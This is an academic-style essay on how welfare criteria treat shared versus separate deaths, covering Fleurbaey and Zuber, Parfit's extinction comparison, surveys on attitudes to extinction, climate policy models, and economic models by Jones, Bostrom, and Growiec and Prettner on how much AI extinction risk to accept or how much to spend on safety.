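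Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest two other ways to ease the conflict. If each generation is sure to be better off than the one before, the generalized Gini criteria satisfy both ex ante Pareto and strong forms of separability, but this assumption excludes the disasters that cause most concern. Alternatively, the planner could accept that unaffected people sometimes matter. In their example, Robinson climbs a tree and might fall while Friday is on the other side of the island. Friday can be the worst-off person if Robinson succeeds but not if he falls, so a planner who cares about the worst off has a reason to take Friday into account.

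### Preventing a catastrophe for the next generation

The preference for shared fates depends on who belongs to the group. In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) consider a tax on the present generation that would make a catastrophe in the next one less likely. They compare the tax a utilitarian would accept with the tax Fleurbaey's criterion supports.

Suppose the two generations are equally large, utility equals consumption, φ is the square root function, and the catastrophe is improbable. The last two columns show how much consumption per person the planner would take from the present generation to lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point.

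| Present generation | Next generation without catastrophe | Next generation after catastrophe | Utilitarian | Fleurbaey's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.067 |

In the first row, the catastrophe would leave the next generation far worse off than the present one, and Fleurbaey's planner would pay 50% more than the utilitarian to prevent it. In the second, it would only stop the next generation from becoming richer than the present one, and his planner would pay little more than half as much as the utilitarian. In both rows, the members of the next generation share the same fate, but the present generation doesn't share it. A planner who counts both generations therefore judges that the first catastrophe would create a large inequality.

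In the same work, Fleurbaey and Zuber also allow people to differ in their willingness to take risks. The planner still replaces each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, then takes a weighted sum of people's expected utilities from the resulting equal prospect. Fleurbaey and Zuber then try a stronger form of Pareto, under which the planner must also respect unanimous preferences between a riskless but unequal outcome and a risk that everyone shares equally. Suppose the planner also obeys expected utility theory, never prefers more inequality, and ranks riskless outcomes without regard to people's attitudes to risk. The only remaining criterion is to judge every outcome by its worst-off person and every risk by the attitude of the most cautious person, and a planner who used it would treat one death as being as bad as extinction.

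### A puzzle about cautious people

A further difficulty arises even when there is only one person. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) begins from three principles: the planner should respect dominance; the planner should respect each person's own preferences between prospects; and when there is no risk, people's caution or boldness should make no difference to how well off they are.

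Suppose Ann can have $22,500 for certain or an even chance of $10,000 or $40,000. If she is cautious, and her utility is the square root of her income, the options are equally good for her. If she is bold and cares only about average income, she prefers the gamble, which averages $25,000. By the third principle, a cautious Ann and a bold Ann are equally well off with any given income. The gamble gives both the same income in each state, so by dominance it is equally good for both, and so is the certain income. Since the two options are equally good for the cautious Ann, they must be equally good for the bold one, which contradicts her preference.

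The planner therefore has to give up one of the principles. A planner who gives up dominance could compare people by the certain income that each would accept in place of a gamble. But a bold person with an even chance of $9,000 or $37,000 would then count as better off than a cautious one with an even chance of $10,000 or $40,000, although the cautious one is sure to end up richer. Fleurbaey and Zuber find the other two options more reasonable. The planner can treat caution as making people worse off even when there is no risk, or can evaluate everyone's risks with a standard utility function that may not match their own attitudes.

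The same conflict arises for a whole society if the planner respects preferences only about risks that everyone shares equally, as Fleurbaey's criterion requires. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025), in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, find that it also affects policies for future people, whose preferences nobody knows yet. One of their solutions gives up ex ante Pareto. The planner still calculates the equivalent for each state, but chooses an attitude to risk instead of taking it from the people affected. That choice can reverse the ranking of Ann and Bob's three patterns. With the square root as φ, the fixed pattern has an equivalent of 0.25 for certain, and the shared pattern has an even chance of 1 or 0. If the planner takes the expected square root of the equivalents, all three patterns score 0.5. With the more cautious fourth root, the fixed, independent and shared patterns score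 0.71, 0.60 and 0.50, so the shared pattern ranks last.

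## Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it contains

Extinction differs from other disasters in that everyone dies together and nobody lives afterwards, but either can happen without the other. If a disease made everyone infertile but otherwise left them healthy, humanity would die out even though people died one at a time and at the usual ages. If a landslide buried a village, all its residents would die together, but humanity would continue. Catastrophe avoidance gives us a reason to worry about the landslide but not about the infertility.

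### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and the larger one would kill another 80 million. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that Parfit expected most people to think the step from peace to the smaller war was the greater loss. Parfit thought the loss of the last 1% was greater, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and humanity might have a long future.

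An aversion to large death tolls can't plausibly produce Parfit's answer. A planner who scores each war by the square of its death toll still finds the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people 49 times as great as the step from that war to extinction. To reverse the order, the planner would have to raise the death toll to at least the 69th power. A war that killed half of humanity would then count as less than a billionth of a billionth as bad as extinction.

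If each good life that never begins is as great a loss as a death, the last step is greater than the first as long as the survivors would have more than 7.84 billion descendants, about one generation of today's size. Schubert and colleagues quote Bostrom's estimate that humanity could have at least 10¹⁶ more lives. With that many lives, the last step is over a million times as great as the first.

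### Counting the people who would have lived

Fleurbaey traces catastrophe avoidance to worry about later generations, and thinks it disappears once the planner counts them. Adding a child, Clara, to the example of Ann and Bob shows how this works. She will be born if at least one of them survives. Her life would be worth 1, like theirs, and the planner gives her a utility of 0 if she is never born.

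| | Fixed | Independent | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Clara is born | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Expected loss without counting Clara | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss counting Clara | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The last row matches the scores from the planner who treated losing both Ann and Bob as three times as bad as losing one. But the planner here only adds up expected utilities and is still neutral about correlation. The shared pattern ranks last because it halves Clara's chance of living. A planner who counts Clara and also triples the score for losing both Ann and Bob counts Clara twice.

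The explanation also limits what the worry can justify. In a world of billions, an industrial accident that kills 1,000 people leaves about as many future people as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Concern for later generations is therefore a reason to prevent extinction and the collapses that might lead to it, but hardly a reason for stricter limits on refineries.

Fleurbaey's model has a fixed population, with a utility for every person in every state. To include Clara, a planner has to assign her a utility in the state where she never exists. A planner who chooses 0 assumes that adding a good life makes the world better, which many philosophers deny.

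### When the future is the same either way

To test Fleurbaey's explanation, suppose that only 1,000 people are left alive and all are too old to have children. An illness will soon kill them all unless a doctor acts. One drug would save exactly 500, chosen at random. Another has an even chance of saving all 1,000 or none. Each person has a 50% chance of survival with either drug, and there will be no later generation either way. If Fleurbaey is right, the second drug should seem no worse than the first. It may even seem better, since the first is sure to leave 500 survivors in mourning.

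Now suppose the 1,000 patients live in a remote settlement and billions of other people live elsewhere. Again, the choice makes no difference to later generations. Yeo's rescue at sea was a case of this kind. The least popular answer was that the captain must choose the sure plan, and this result fits Fleurbaey's explanation.

Someone might accept the gamble for the settlement but refuse it for the last people alive. Such a person presumably thinks it matters that someone is alive, even if only for a few more decades, since the doctor's choice affects no later generations in either case. A defender of catastrophe avoidance can hold this view, but it doesn't support a general aversion to deaths that occur together, because it gives special importance to the last survivor and none to whether the other 999 deaths are correlated.

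The defender can also ask the same question about the whole of history. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance that every life from now on will be worth 2 units or that every life will be worth nothing, while the alternative guarantees 0.99 for each life. Everyone shares the gamble's risk and has an expected utility of 1, so Fleurbaey's axioms require the planner to take it. People who refuse can't be worrying about a generation outside the gamble, since it includes every future life.

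Fleurbaey can answer that the utilities are meant to reflect how much risk is worth taking for each person's sake, so this planner is more cautious than is good for anyone. The defender might say that individual bad luck averages out over a population, whereas humanity has only one history. But each person also has only one life, and under expected utility theory they should still accept good gambles with it. The defender must then rely on the judgement that the whole of history is different, and Bommier and Zuber's criterion can accommodate that judgement only by also discounting later generations.

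### Value beyond anyone's welfare

Some philosophers think extinction would destroy things that are valuable for reasons other than anyone's welfare. Each generation inherits sciences, arts and political causes from the one before, and extinction would leave all of them unfinished. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last, so people who value these activities have reason to regret their end, even if nobody would be left to miss them.

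A planner can represent this view by adding a fixed value *h* to every outcome in which humanity continues. In a society of 1,000, each of the first 999 deaths then reduces total value by one life, and the last reduces it by 1 + *h*. Without counting future people, Parfit's judgement follows only if *h* exceeds the value of 7.84 billion lives. If *h* were worth a billion lives, the step from peace to the smaller war would still be a much greater loss than the step from that war to extinction.

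The view conflicts with ex ante Pareto because *h* isn't part of anyone's good. If *h* equals the value of all the lives now at stake, the planner would expose everyone to independent risks of almost 2% to avoid a shared risk of 1%. This would nearly double each person's chance of death to secure something that benefits none of them.

It also matters what counts as humanity continuing. If an AI system killed every human and then carried on with science and art, the deaths would be as bad as in any other extinction, but some of humanity's projects might survive. Some philosophers define humanity broadly enough to include machine descendants and wouldn't call this outcome extinction.

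### Bad only for those who die

On the opposite view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who exist. Jan Narveson argued that we have no duty to create happy people, so it would not be wrong for everyone to choose not to have children, even if humanity ended as a result. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had called a universal refusal to have children the greatest conceivable crime.

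People who agree with Narveson can still regard a violent extinction as the worst possible disaster, since no other could kill as many people. It might also cause a special despair, because its victims couldn't console themselves that others would carry on. But apart from such suffering, on their view, the last 80 million deaths in Parfit's larger war are no worse than any other 80 million. A planner who holds this view and adds up expected utilities treats a 1% chance of extinction like the certain loss of 80 million people.

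This view has trouble with miserable futures. Most people think it would be wrong to create a generation that would know nothing but pain. If the suffering of people who don't yet exist is a reason not to create them, defenders of the view need to explain why the happiness of such people would be no reason to create them. But those who count a life that never begins as equal to a death must also explain why a couple's decision not to have a child isn't as great a loss as a death.

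### Experiments on attitudes to extinction

Schubert and colleagues put Parfit's comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. They replaced war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller catastrophe's death toll from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then judged whether the step from 0 to 80% or from 80% to 100% was greater.

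Some participants got one of four other versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. The third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. In the fourth, if humanity avoided extinction, it would recover if necessary and then live for a very long time in a world free of war, crime and sadness. The table gives the percentage who judged the step to 100% to be greater.

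| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Every change raised the percentage, although the effect of sterility in the American sample could have been due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to neglect the long-term consequences. The sterility version supports this, because nobody dies early in it, but later generations are still lost.

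Some answers can be read in other ways. A participant who expected the survivors of the smaller catastrophe to live in ruins forever could care deeply about the future and still judge the step to 80% greater. The utopian version rules this out by promising a full recovery, so that promise may explain part of the version's effect. Conversely, a participant who scored disasters by the fourth power of the death toll would judge the step to 100% greater without considering the future.

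The same experiment gave very different results with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% judged the step to 100% to be the greater one in the original version, and 95% did in the utopian version. The 71 participants came from an effective altruism newsletter and similar groups, and many may have joined because they already held this view. Among the British and American participants, those who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. This is only weak evidence that reflection leads people to this judgement, since people who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways.

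These results don't fit easily with Fleurbaey's explanation. If people feared shared disasters because they were thinking of lost generations, we would expect them to think of those generations when asked directly about extinction, but most apparently didn't until prompted. However, most participants in studies of ordinary accidents weren't averse to catastrophe either. The explanation could still be right about the minority who were averse, but Schubert and colleagues didn't ask the same people about both extinction and ordinary accidents.

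In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% considered extinction bad. Respondents thought it was worse the better they expected the future to be. When they were asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. Public opinion is therefore not much help in deciding between Narveson and Sidgwick.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found similar views in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% of participants in three surveys thought extinction within about a century would be bad, and 7% to 9% thought it would be good. When Americans rated possible reasons why extinction would be bad, they most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of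 the people dying. Only the last is about the victims, which suggests that people do recognise the other losses when they are shown a list that includes them.

People's priorities are a less clear guide to how much weight they give extinction. The median American estimate of its probability this century was 5%, which implies 400 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Yet Americans ranked preventing it sixth of eight social goals, just below improving law and order. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues asked half of them to first consider a risk to a city of a million. This lowered the median probability at which they would make preventing extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how they ranked extinction against other issues. A short course in calculating expected values didn't change the ranking either. Some participants may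 doubt that spending on prevention would achieve much, so a low ranking doesn't show that they think extinction is only moderately bad.

Coleman and colleagues mentioned advanced AI only as one of several possible causes. Surveys about AI itself more often measure how likely people think a disaster is. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 48% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. This figure doesn't show whether they think extinction would be worse than the deaths it would involve.

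### Climate policy with a risk of extinction

Méjean and colleagues use climate models to examine policy when extinction matters only because it prevents later generations from living. The models don't count the deaths of people already alive. As before, *β* sets how much weight the planner gives to the total number of people who ever live. A second parameter, *η*, measures aversion to inequality between generations.

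The annual risk of extinction is 0.1% as long as warming stays below 1°C, and each further degree adds an amount *b*. If *b* is 0.1 percentage points, a century at 2°C lowers humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 82%. There is hardly any data to estimate *b* from, so Méjean and colleagues tried values from one in ten million to one in 100. They compared business as usual with policies that limit warming to 3°C or 2°C. The table shows which option the planner chooses when *b* is one in a million.

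| Inequality aversion (*η*) | *β* = 0 (average utility) | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 1 (total utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 3°C | 3°C | 2°C |
| 3 to 5 | Business as usual | 2°C | 2°C |

When *η* is 3 or more, even a slight weight on population size moves the planner from the weakest policy to the strictest. If *b* is at least one in 10,000, the planner chooses the 2°C limit in every case in the table. The calculation has to cover about 10,000 years, because a shorter one omits much of the future that the policy protects and can wrongly favor business as usual.

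Economists usually find that more inequality aversion weakens climate policy. Future generations will probably be richer, so a planner who dislikes inequality hesitates to make the present generation pay for them. A risk of extinction changes this because it threatens people's existence as well as their income. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2023) explain in *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* that a planner who is more averse to inequality gives less weight to ordinary future climate damage but more to the catastrophe.

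A small example shows both effects. Suppose a life is barely worth living at a consumption of 1, people now consume 10, and an equally large future generation would consume 40. A policy would prevent a 1% loss in that generation's consumption and raise its chance of existing by one in 1,000. With the utility function that Méjean and colleagues use and *β* = 1, the planner would give up the following percentages of present consumption.

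| *η* | To prevent the damage | To raise the chance of existence | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.99% | 0.34% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.37% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.97% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 4.65% | 4.7% |

If the policy costs 2% of present consumption, planners with the lowest and the highest inequality aversion accept it and those in between refuse. Those with the lowest aversion accept it mainly to make future people richer. Those with the highest aversion care little about making rich people richer, so they also think people who already consume 10 lose little by giving some of it up, and they consider that loss small compared with someone else's whole life.

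An earlier version, *When opposites attract*, compares 250 limits on total carbon emissions between 2015 and 2250. With *η* at 2.5 and *β* at 0.5, the best limit is 4,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if warming doesn't affect the risk of extinction, and 2,800 billion if each degree of warming adds one in ten million to that risk. When each degree adds at least one in 1,000, the best limit is 400 billion tonnes, the strictest of the 250, for every combination of *η* and *β*. But if each degree adds one in ten, the planner relaxes the limit, because humanity is then so unlikely to last that people may as well consume now.

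The agreement between opposite views also ends when *β* is 0. The planner then cares only about average utility, so adding another generation has little value unless it raises the average, and high inequality aversion again leads to weak policies. In these models, a stronger aversion to gambling with humanity's survival does not make policy stricter either. When *η* is 2.5 and *b* is one in a million, a planner with *β* at 1, who is neutral about gambles over how many people will ever live, chooses the 2°C limit. A planner with *β* at 0.1, who is strongly averse to those gambles, chooses 3°C, because a lower *β* also gives less value to the people whom extinction would prevent from living.

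## What economic models of AI risk assume about collective death

Unlike Méjean and colleagues, economists who model AI usually start from the deaths of people already alive. They work out how much risk of death each person should accept in return for faster growth or a longer life, then apply the answer to a danger that would kill everyone at once. This step is valid only if it makes no difference whether people die together or separately.

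### How long to use a dangerous technology

In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagines a society of *N* people that can use an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and if people survive, they consume the resulting amount *c* forever. If death has a utility of zero and *ρ* is the discount rate, expected total utility after *T* years of use is

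e^(−*δT*) × (*N*/*ρ*) × *u*(*c*).

Another year of use risks losing all of this with probability *δ*, but raises consumption by *g* if people survive. The planner should stop when the two effects balance, which happens when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*.

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, or *u*(*c*)/[*c* × *u*′(*c*)]. Jones puts it at about six for the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year.

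Suppose consumption grows by 10% a year with AI (*g*), the annual risk of extinction is 1% (*δ*), and utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The planner then uses AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. This takes 40 years, makes people 55 times as rich and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.

The size of the population cancels out of the rule, since everyone gains from growth and everyone loses if the world ends. For the same reason, e^(−*δT*) could equally be the fraction of people who survive, and the planner would still use AI for 40 years even if doing so were certain to kill a random third of humanity. Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that many people don't consider a 10% chance of extinction equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, and that their view could justify more caution. In later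 slides, Jones (2025) states the neutral assumption directly: "Just total risk that matters".

To see how much depends on it, suppose the planner maximises the expected value of total welfare raised to a power *a*, with extinction still worth zero. When *a* is below 1, the planner is averse to catastrophe. The rule becomes

*v*(*c*) = *a* × *g*/*δ*.

If *a* is 0.7, the planner stops using AI when *v* reaches 7. This takes ten years, with a 9.5% risk of extinction, and makes people 2.7 times as rich. If *a* is 0.5, the planner would stop at 5, but *v* is already 6, so the planner never uses AI. The cutoff is 0.6, where losing everyone is 2.9 times as bad as losing half the population. The planner who scored losing both Ann and Bob as three times as bad as losing one of them has an *a* just below 0.6, and so would never use AI.

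Fleurbaey's criterion leaves the original rule unchanged if everyone consumes the same amount, because everyone is then equally well off within each state. His planner differs from the utilitarian one only if AI kills some people and spares others. The table compares that case with one in which everyone lives or dies together.

| What the planner maximises | AI kills everyone or no one | AI is certain to kill a random fraction |
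|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | 40 years, 33% risk | 40 years, 33% die |
| Expected total welfare to the power 0.7 | 10 years, 9.5% risk | 40 years, 33% die |
| Expected total welfare to the power 0.5 | Never | 40 years, 33% die |
| Fleurbaey's criterion with a square root | 40 years, 33% risk | Never |

The third row shows that aversion to catastrophe doesn't necessarily make a planner humane. This planner refuses to use AI at all if it might kill everyone, but would let it kill a third of humanity for certain to make the rest 55 times as rich. When the death toll is certain, total welfare is certain too, so raising it to a power doesn't change which policy maximizes it.

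The effect in the first column is large partly because, under logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises so slowly with consumption that a small change in the stopping point adds or removes many years of growth. Jones also considers utility functions that flatten faster, described by a coefficient of risk aversion *γ*, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When *γ* is 2, the neutral planner stops after 4.5 years, at a 4% risk, and the planner whose *a* is 0.7 stops after 1.3 years, at a 1.3% risk. The choice of *γ* therefore changes the neutral planner's answer more than the exponent 0.7 does at a given *γ*.

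The verdict also depends on the estimate of the danger. In the rule, the exponent *a* has the same effect as dividing the annual risk *δ* by *a*, so a planner with *a* at 0.5 acts like a neutral one who thinks AI is twice as dangerous. Jones finds that if *δ* is 2% instead of 1%, even the neutral planner never uses AI, and he describes both figures as made up. Not knowing whether the annual risk is 1% or 2% is therefore as much reason to be unsure about the verdict as not knowing whether to choose neutrality or an exponent of one half.

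### Trading cancer deaths for extinction risk

In his second model, Jones lets AI reduce ordinary mortality. Society adopts AI once, and doing so carries a single risk that everyone dies immediately. If people survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, and the annual death rate may fall from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The planner adopts AI if the risk is below a cutoff *δ*\*. If total welfare is raised to the power *a*, the cutoff becomes 1 − (1 − *δ*\*)^*a*. The table gives Jones's cutoffs and then those of two catastrophe-averse planners.

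| Benefits of AI | *γ* | Neutral | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 2 | 4.9% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Faster growth | 3 | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Faster growth and half the mortality | 2 | 29.0% | 21.3% | 15.7% |
| Faster growth and half the mortality | 3 | 26.5% | 19.4% | 14.3% |

Lower mortality raises the cutoffs so much because a neutral planner counts a death from cancer and a death in an extinction the same. Extra years of life also do not lose value the way extra consumption does for people who are already rich. A catastrophe-averse planner gives extra weight to deaths in an extinction but not to cancer deaths, because people die of cancer one at a time and the total number is almost certain. Even so, the planner with an exponent of 0.5 would accept a one-in-seven chance of extinction to halve mortality when *γ* is 3.

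Caring more about the distant future doesn't necessarily lower the acceptable risk. Jones gives an example in which the same number of people are born every year, each with a fixed lifespan, and the planner doesn't discount the future. Doubling the lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it. If welfare instead rises with population raised to the power of 0.7 or 0.5, the limit is 38% or 29%. These limits hold only if lives would never get longer without the gamble. If society could reach the same medical results later at a lower risk, the planner would be weighing a permanent gain in safety against a temporary loss of lifespan.

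### A 97% chance of extinction

Bostrom considers only people who are already alive and measures outcomes by how long they live. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

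(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any risk up to 97%, but that limit depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life expectancy. If the increase is only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33%.

In a footnote, Bostrom adds that *x* could instead be the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A critic in an online discussion of the paper responded that if only this fraction counts, the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97% of people for certain and give the remaining 3% their 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan abhorrent. The critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about more than existing people's interests should consider the gamble even worse, since the 3% could have descendants and the gamble would probably leave nobody. The critic concluded that people who reject the killing should also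 reject the gamble.

Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out distribution and the possibility that extra years are worth less in a long life, which his later models address. He also thought there may be reasons to judge killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were equally good. He added that a lottery for survival gives people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

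His last point corresponds to the difference between Fleurbaey's criterion and the sum. The table compares each deal to leaving everyone with 40 years. For simplicity, each person lives exactly the average time, and a life-year has the same value however long the life.

| What the planner maximises | 40 years for all | 97% chance that all die | 97% die for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life-years | 40 | 42 | 42 |
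| Fleurbaey's criterion with a square root | 40 | 42 | 1.3 |
| Square root of average life-years | 6.3 | 1.1 | 6.5 |

A planner who adds up life-years accepts both deals. Fleurbaey's planner accepts the gamble, since everyone shares its result, but rejects the killing because it leaves a few people with immensely long lives and the rest with nothing. The catastrophe-averse planner in the last row refuses to risk everyone's lives, but would kill 97% of people to secure slightly more life-years in total.

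The critic's argument therefore works only if whatever makes the killing abhorrent is also present in the gamble. It is present if people object to the number of deaths, because the expected number is the same in both deals, but not if they object to sacrificing most people for the benefit of a few, because the gamble benefits everyone or no one. As Bostrom said, the two deals also differ in who acts and how. The loss of descendants is a further reason to reject the gamble, but it isn't an objection to shared deaths themselves.

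Both alternatives still set high limits because the survivors live 35 times as long. Fleurbaey's planner would accept a plan certain to kill up to 83% of people, and the catastrophe-averse planner would accept up to an 83% chance of extinction. To lower the acceptable chance of extinction to 10%, a planner would have to raise average life-years to a power of about 0.03. Losing everyone would then be 49 times as bad as losing half of humanity, and multiplying everyone's lifespan by 35 would raise the value of the outcome by only 11%. Someone who thinks a 10% risk is too high would do better to question the 1,400-year figure, or the assumption that the only alternative to launching is never to launch.

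### Diminishing value and priority for the worse off

One of the later models Bostrom mentioned in his reply gives extra years less weight in a long life. It raises discounted, quality-adjusted life-years to a power, with 0.74 as his middle value, based on studies of how people value their own lifespans. Without discounting or differences in quality, this lowers the limit in the simple choice from 97% to 93%.

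He presents the curve as a feature of each person's preferences, but a planner who was mildly averse to catastrophe, with an exponent of 0.74, would use exactly the same formula. The formula averages over ordinary deaths first and applies the curve only to the average number of life-years that follow a successful or failed launch. The two interpretations give different answers when a launch is certain to kill a fraction of humanity. That outcome is exactly as bad as the corresponding chance that everyone dies if the curve describes each person's preferences, but less bad than that chance if it describes the planner's attitude to the total.

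Bostrom then gives more weight to people who are badly off. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and the old and sick may not survive a delay, so he concludes that this weighting favors an earlier launch. If having few years left makes a person badly off, the old get more weight. He also considers a view he calls the "full cup", on which life beyond about seventy adds little. This would favor the young and a later launch, but he rejects it because superintelligence might remove the hardships that make old age unattractive now.

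These weights can't make a planner care whether deaths are correlated, because the planner sets them according to how each person would fare without superintelligence, before considering who dies with whom. Suppose Ann has 10 years left and Bob has 70. With equal weights, a launch that would give each of them 1,400 years is worth any risk of death below 97.1%. If Ann's years count double, it is worth any risk below 97.9%. Neither limit depends on whether Ann and Bob would die together or separately.

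### Waiting for a safer launch

The choice of criterion has a clearer effect on timing. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk of extinction falls as safety research progresses, but people continue to die of ordinary causes while they wait. For someone who maximises life expectancy, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. With his figures for mortality, suppose the risk starts at 50% and each year of research removes 5% of what remains. The table shows when each planner would launch if life-years are neither discounted nor adjusted for quality.

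| What the planner maximises | Wait | Risk at launch | People who die waiting | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average life-years | 9 years | 32% | 20% | 774 years |
| Square root of average life-years | 18 years | 20% | 36% | 731 years |
| Fleurbaey's criterion with a square root | 1 year | 47% | 2% | 718 years |

The catastrophe-averse planner waits nine years longer than the neutral one, twice as long in total. In those nine years, about another 16% of the people now alive die one by one, and the planner accepts this to lower the chance that the rest die together. Fleurbaey's planner launches after about a year because waiting creates inequality. People who die before the launch miss the long lives that others may get, while a failed launch kills everyone still alive.

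In the model, a planner who is averse to inequality would launch at a 47% risk of extinction, which few people who worry about inequality would expect. This happens because the model counts only people who are already alive and assumes that success would benefit them all. If a successful launch gave some people 1,400 years and left others with 40, waiting would no longer be the only source of inequality, and the planner's haste would be harder to justify.

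Because both alternative planners care about the pattern of deaths, they give everyone in this example a shorter life expectancy than the neutral planner does, by 43 years in one case and 56 in the other.

These timings assume that a planner knows the risk at every date. Bostrom also examines a case in which researchers learn by testing the system, so the best plan is a rule for responding to the results. He favors moving quickly until the technology exists and then being ready to pause briefly, since researchers can learn most once they have the real system to study. A catastrophe-averse planner would demand better test results before launching, but would still need a way to estimate the risk.

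### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI and asks what it should pay to make the technology safer. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head.

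In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years, and everyone faces a single risk of extinction at the end of it. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of annual consumption. With cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the formula gives about 1.8% of income.

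The main calculation is more optimistic about safety research. It assumes that society could eliminate half of the 1% risk with unlimited spending, and a quarter of it by spending one year's output. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

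Jones says he treats AI risk the way economists treated mortality in the Covid pandemic. But Covid killed a small fraction of people, whereas the AI risk he has in mind would kill everyone or no one. His model can't distinguish these two patterns because it contains only one person, whose life he values by what people pay to reduce their individual risks.

If a planner considers losing everyone twice as bad as the sum of the individual losses, the value of life in the formula doubles. Doubling the risk has the same effect on the best share to spend, which Jones finds is 23.2% for a 2% risk. Fleurbaey's planner would still spend 15.8%, because everyone shares the same fate. Counting a single future generation as large as the present one raises the share more, to 29.5%.

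Neutrality is therefore compatible with large spending on safety. Jones reaches his main result without counting future people or adding a premium for deaths that occur together. A government that spends almost nothing on the problem can't justify that by rejecting such a premium. It would have to argue that the risk is tiny, that the money would achieve little, or that it shouldn't value lives at $10 million.

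### A much smaller tolerable risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious than Jones or Bostrom, though they too treat extinction like an individual's risk of death. They compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year under human control with one in which AI takes over the main economic and political decisions. After a takeover, growth might rise to 30% if the AI's goals match human interests, but everyone dies immediately if they don't. With a discount rate of 3% and risk aversion of 1.5, a planner should accept the takeover only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

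The low figure comes from the way the model values life, not from aversion to catastrophe. In the utility function, life has no value at a minimum level of consumption, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. They already have more than 99% of the utility that any amount of growth could provide, so they have almost nothing to gain from more growth. The figures also imply that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or about $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year.

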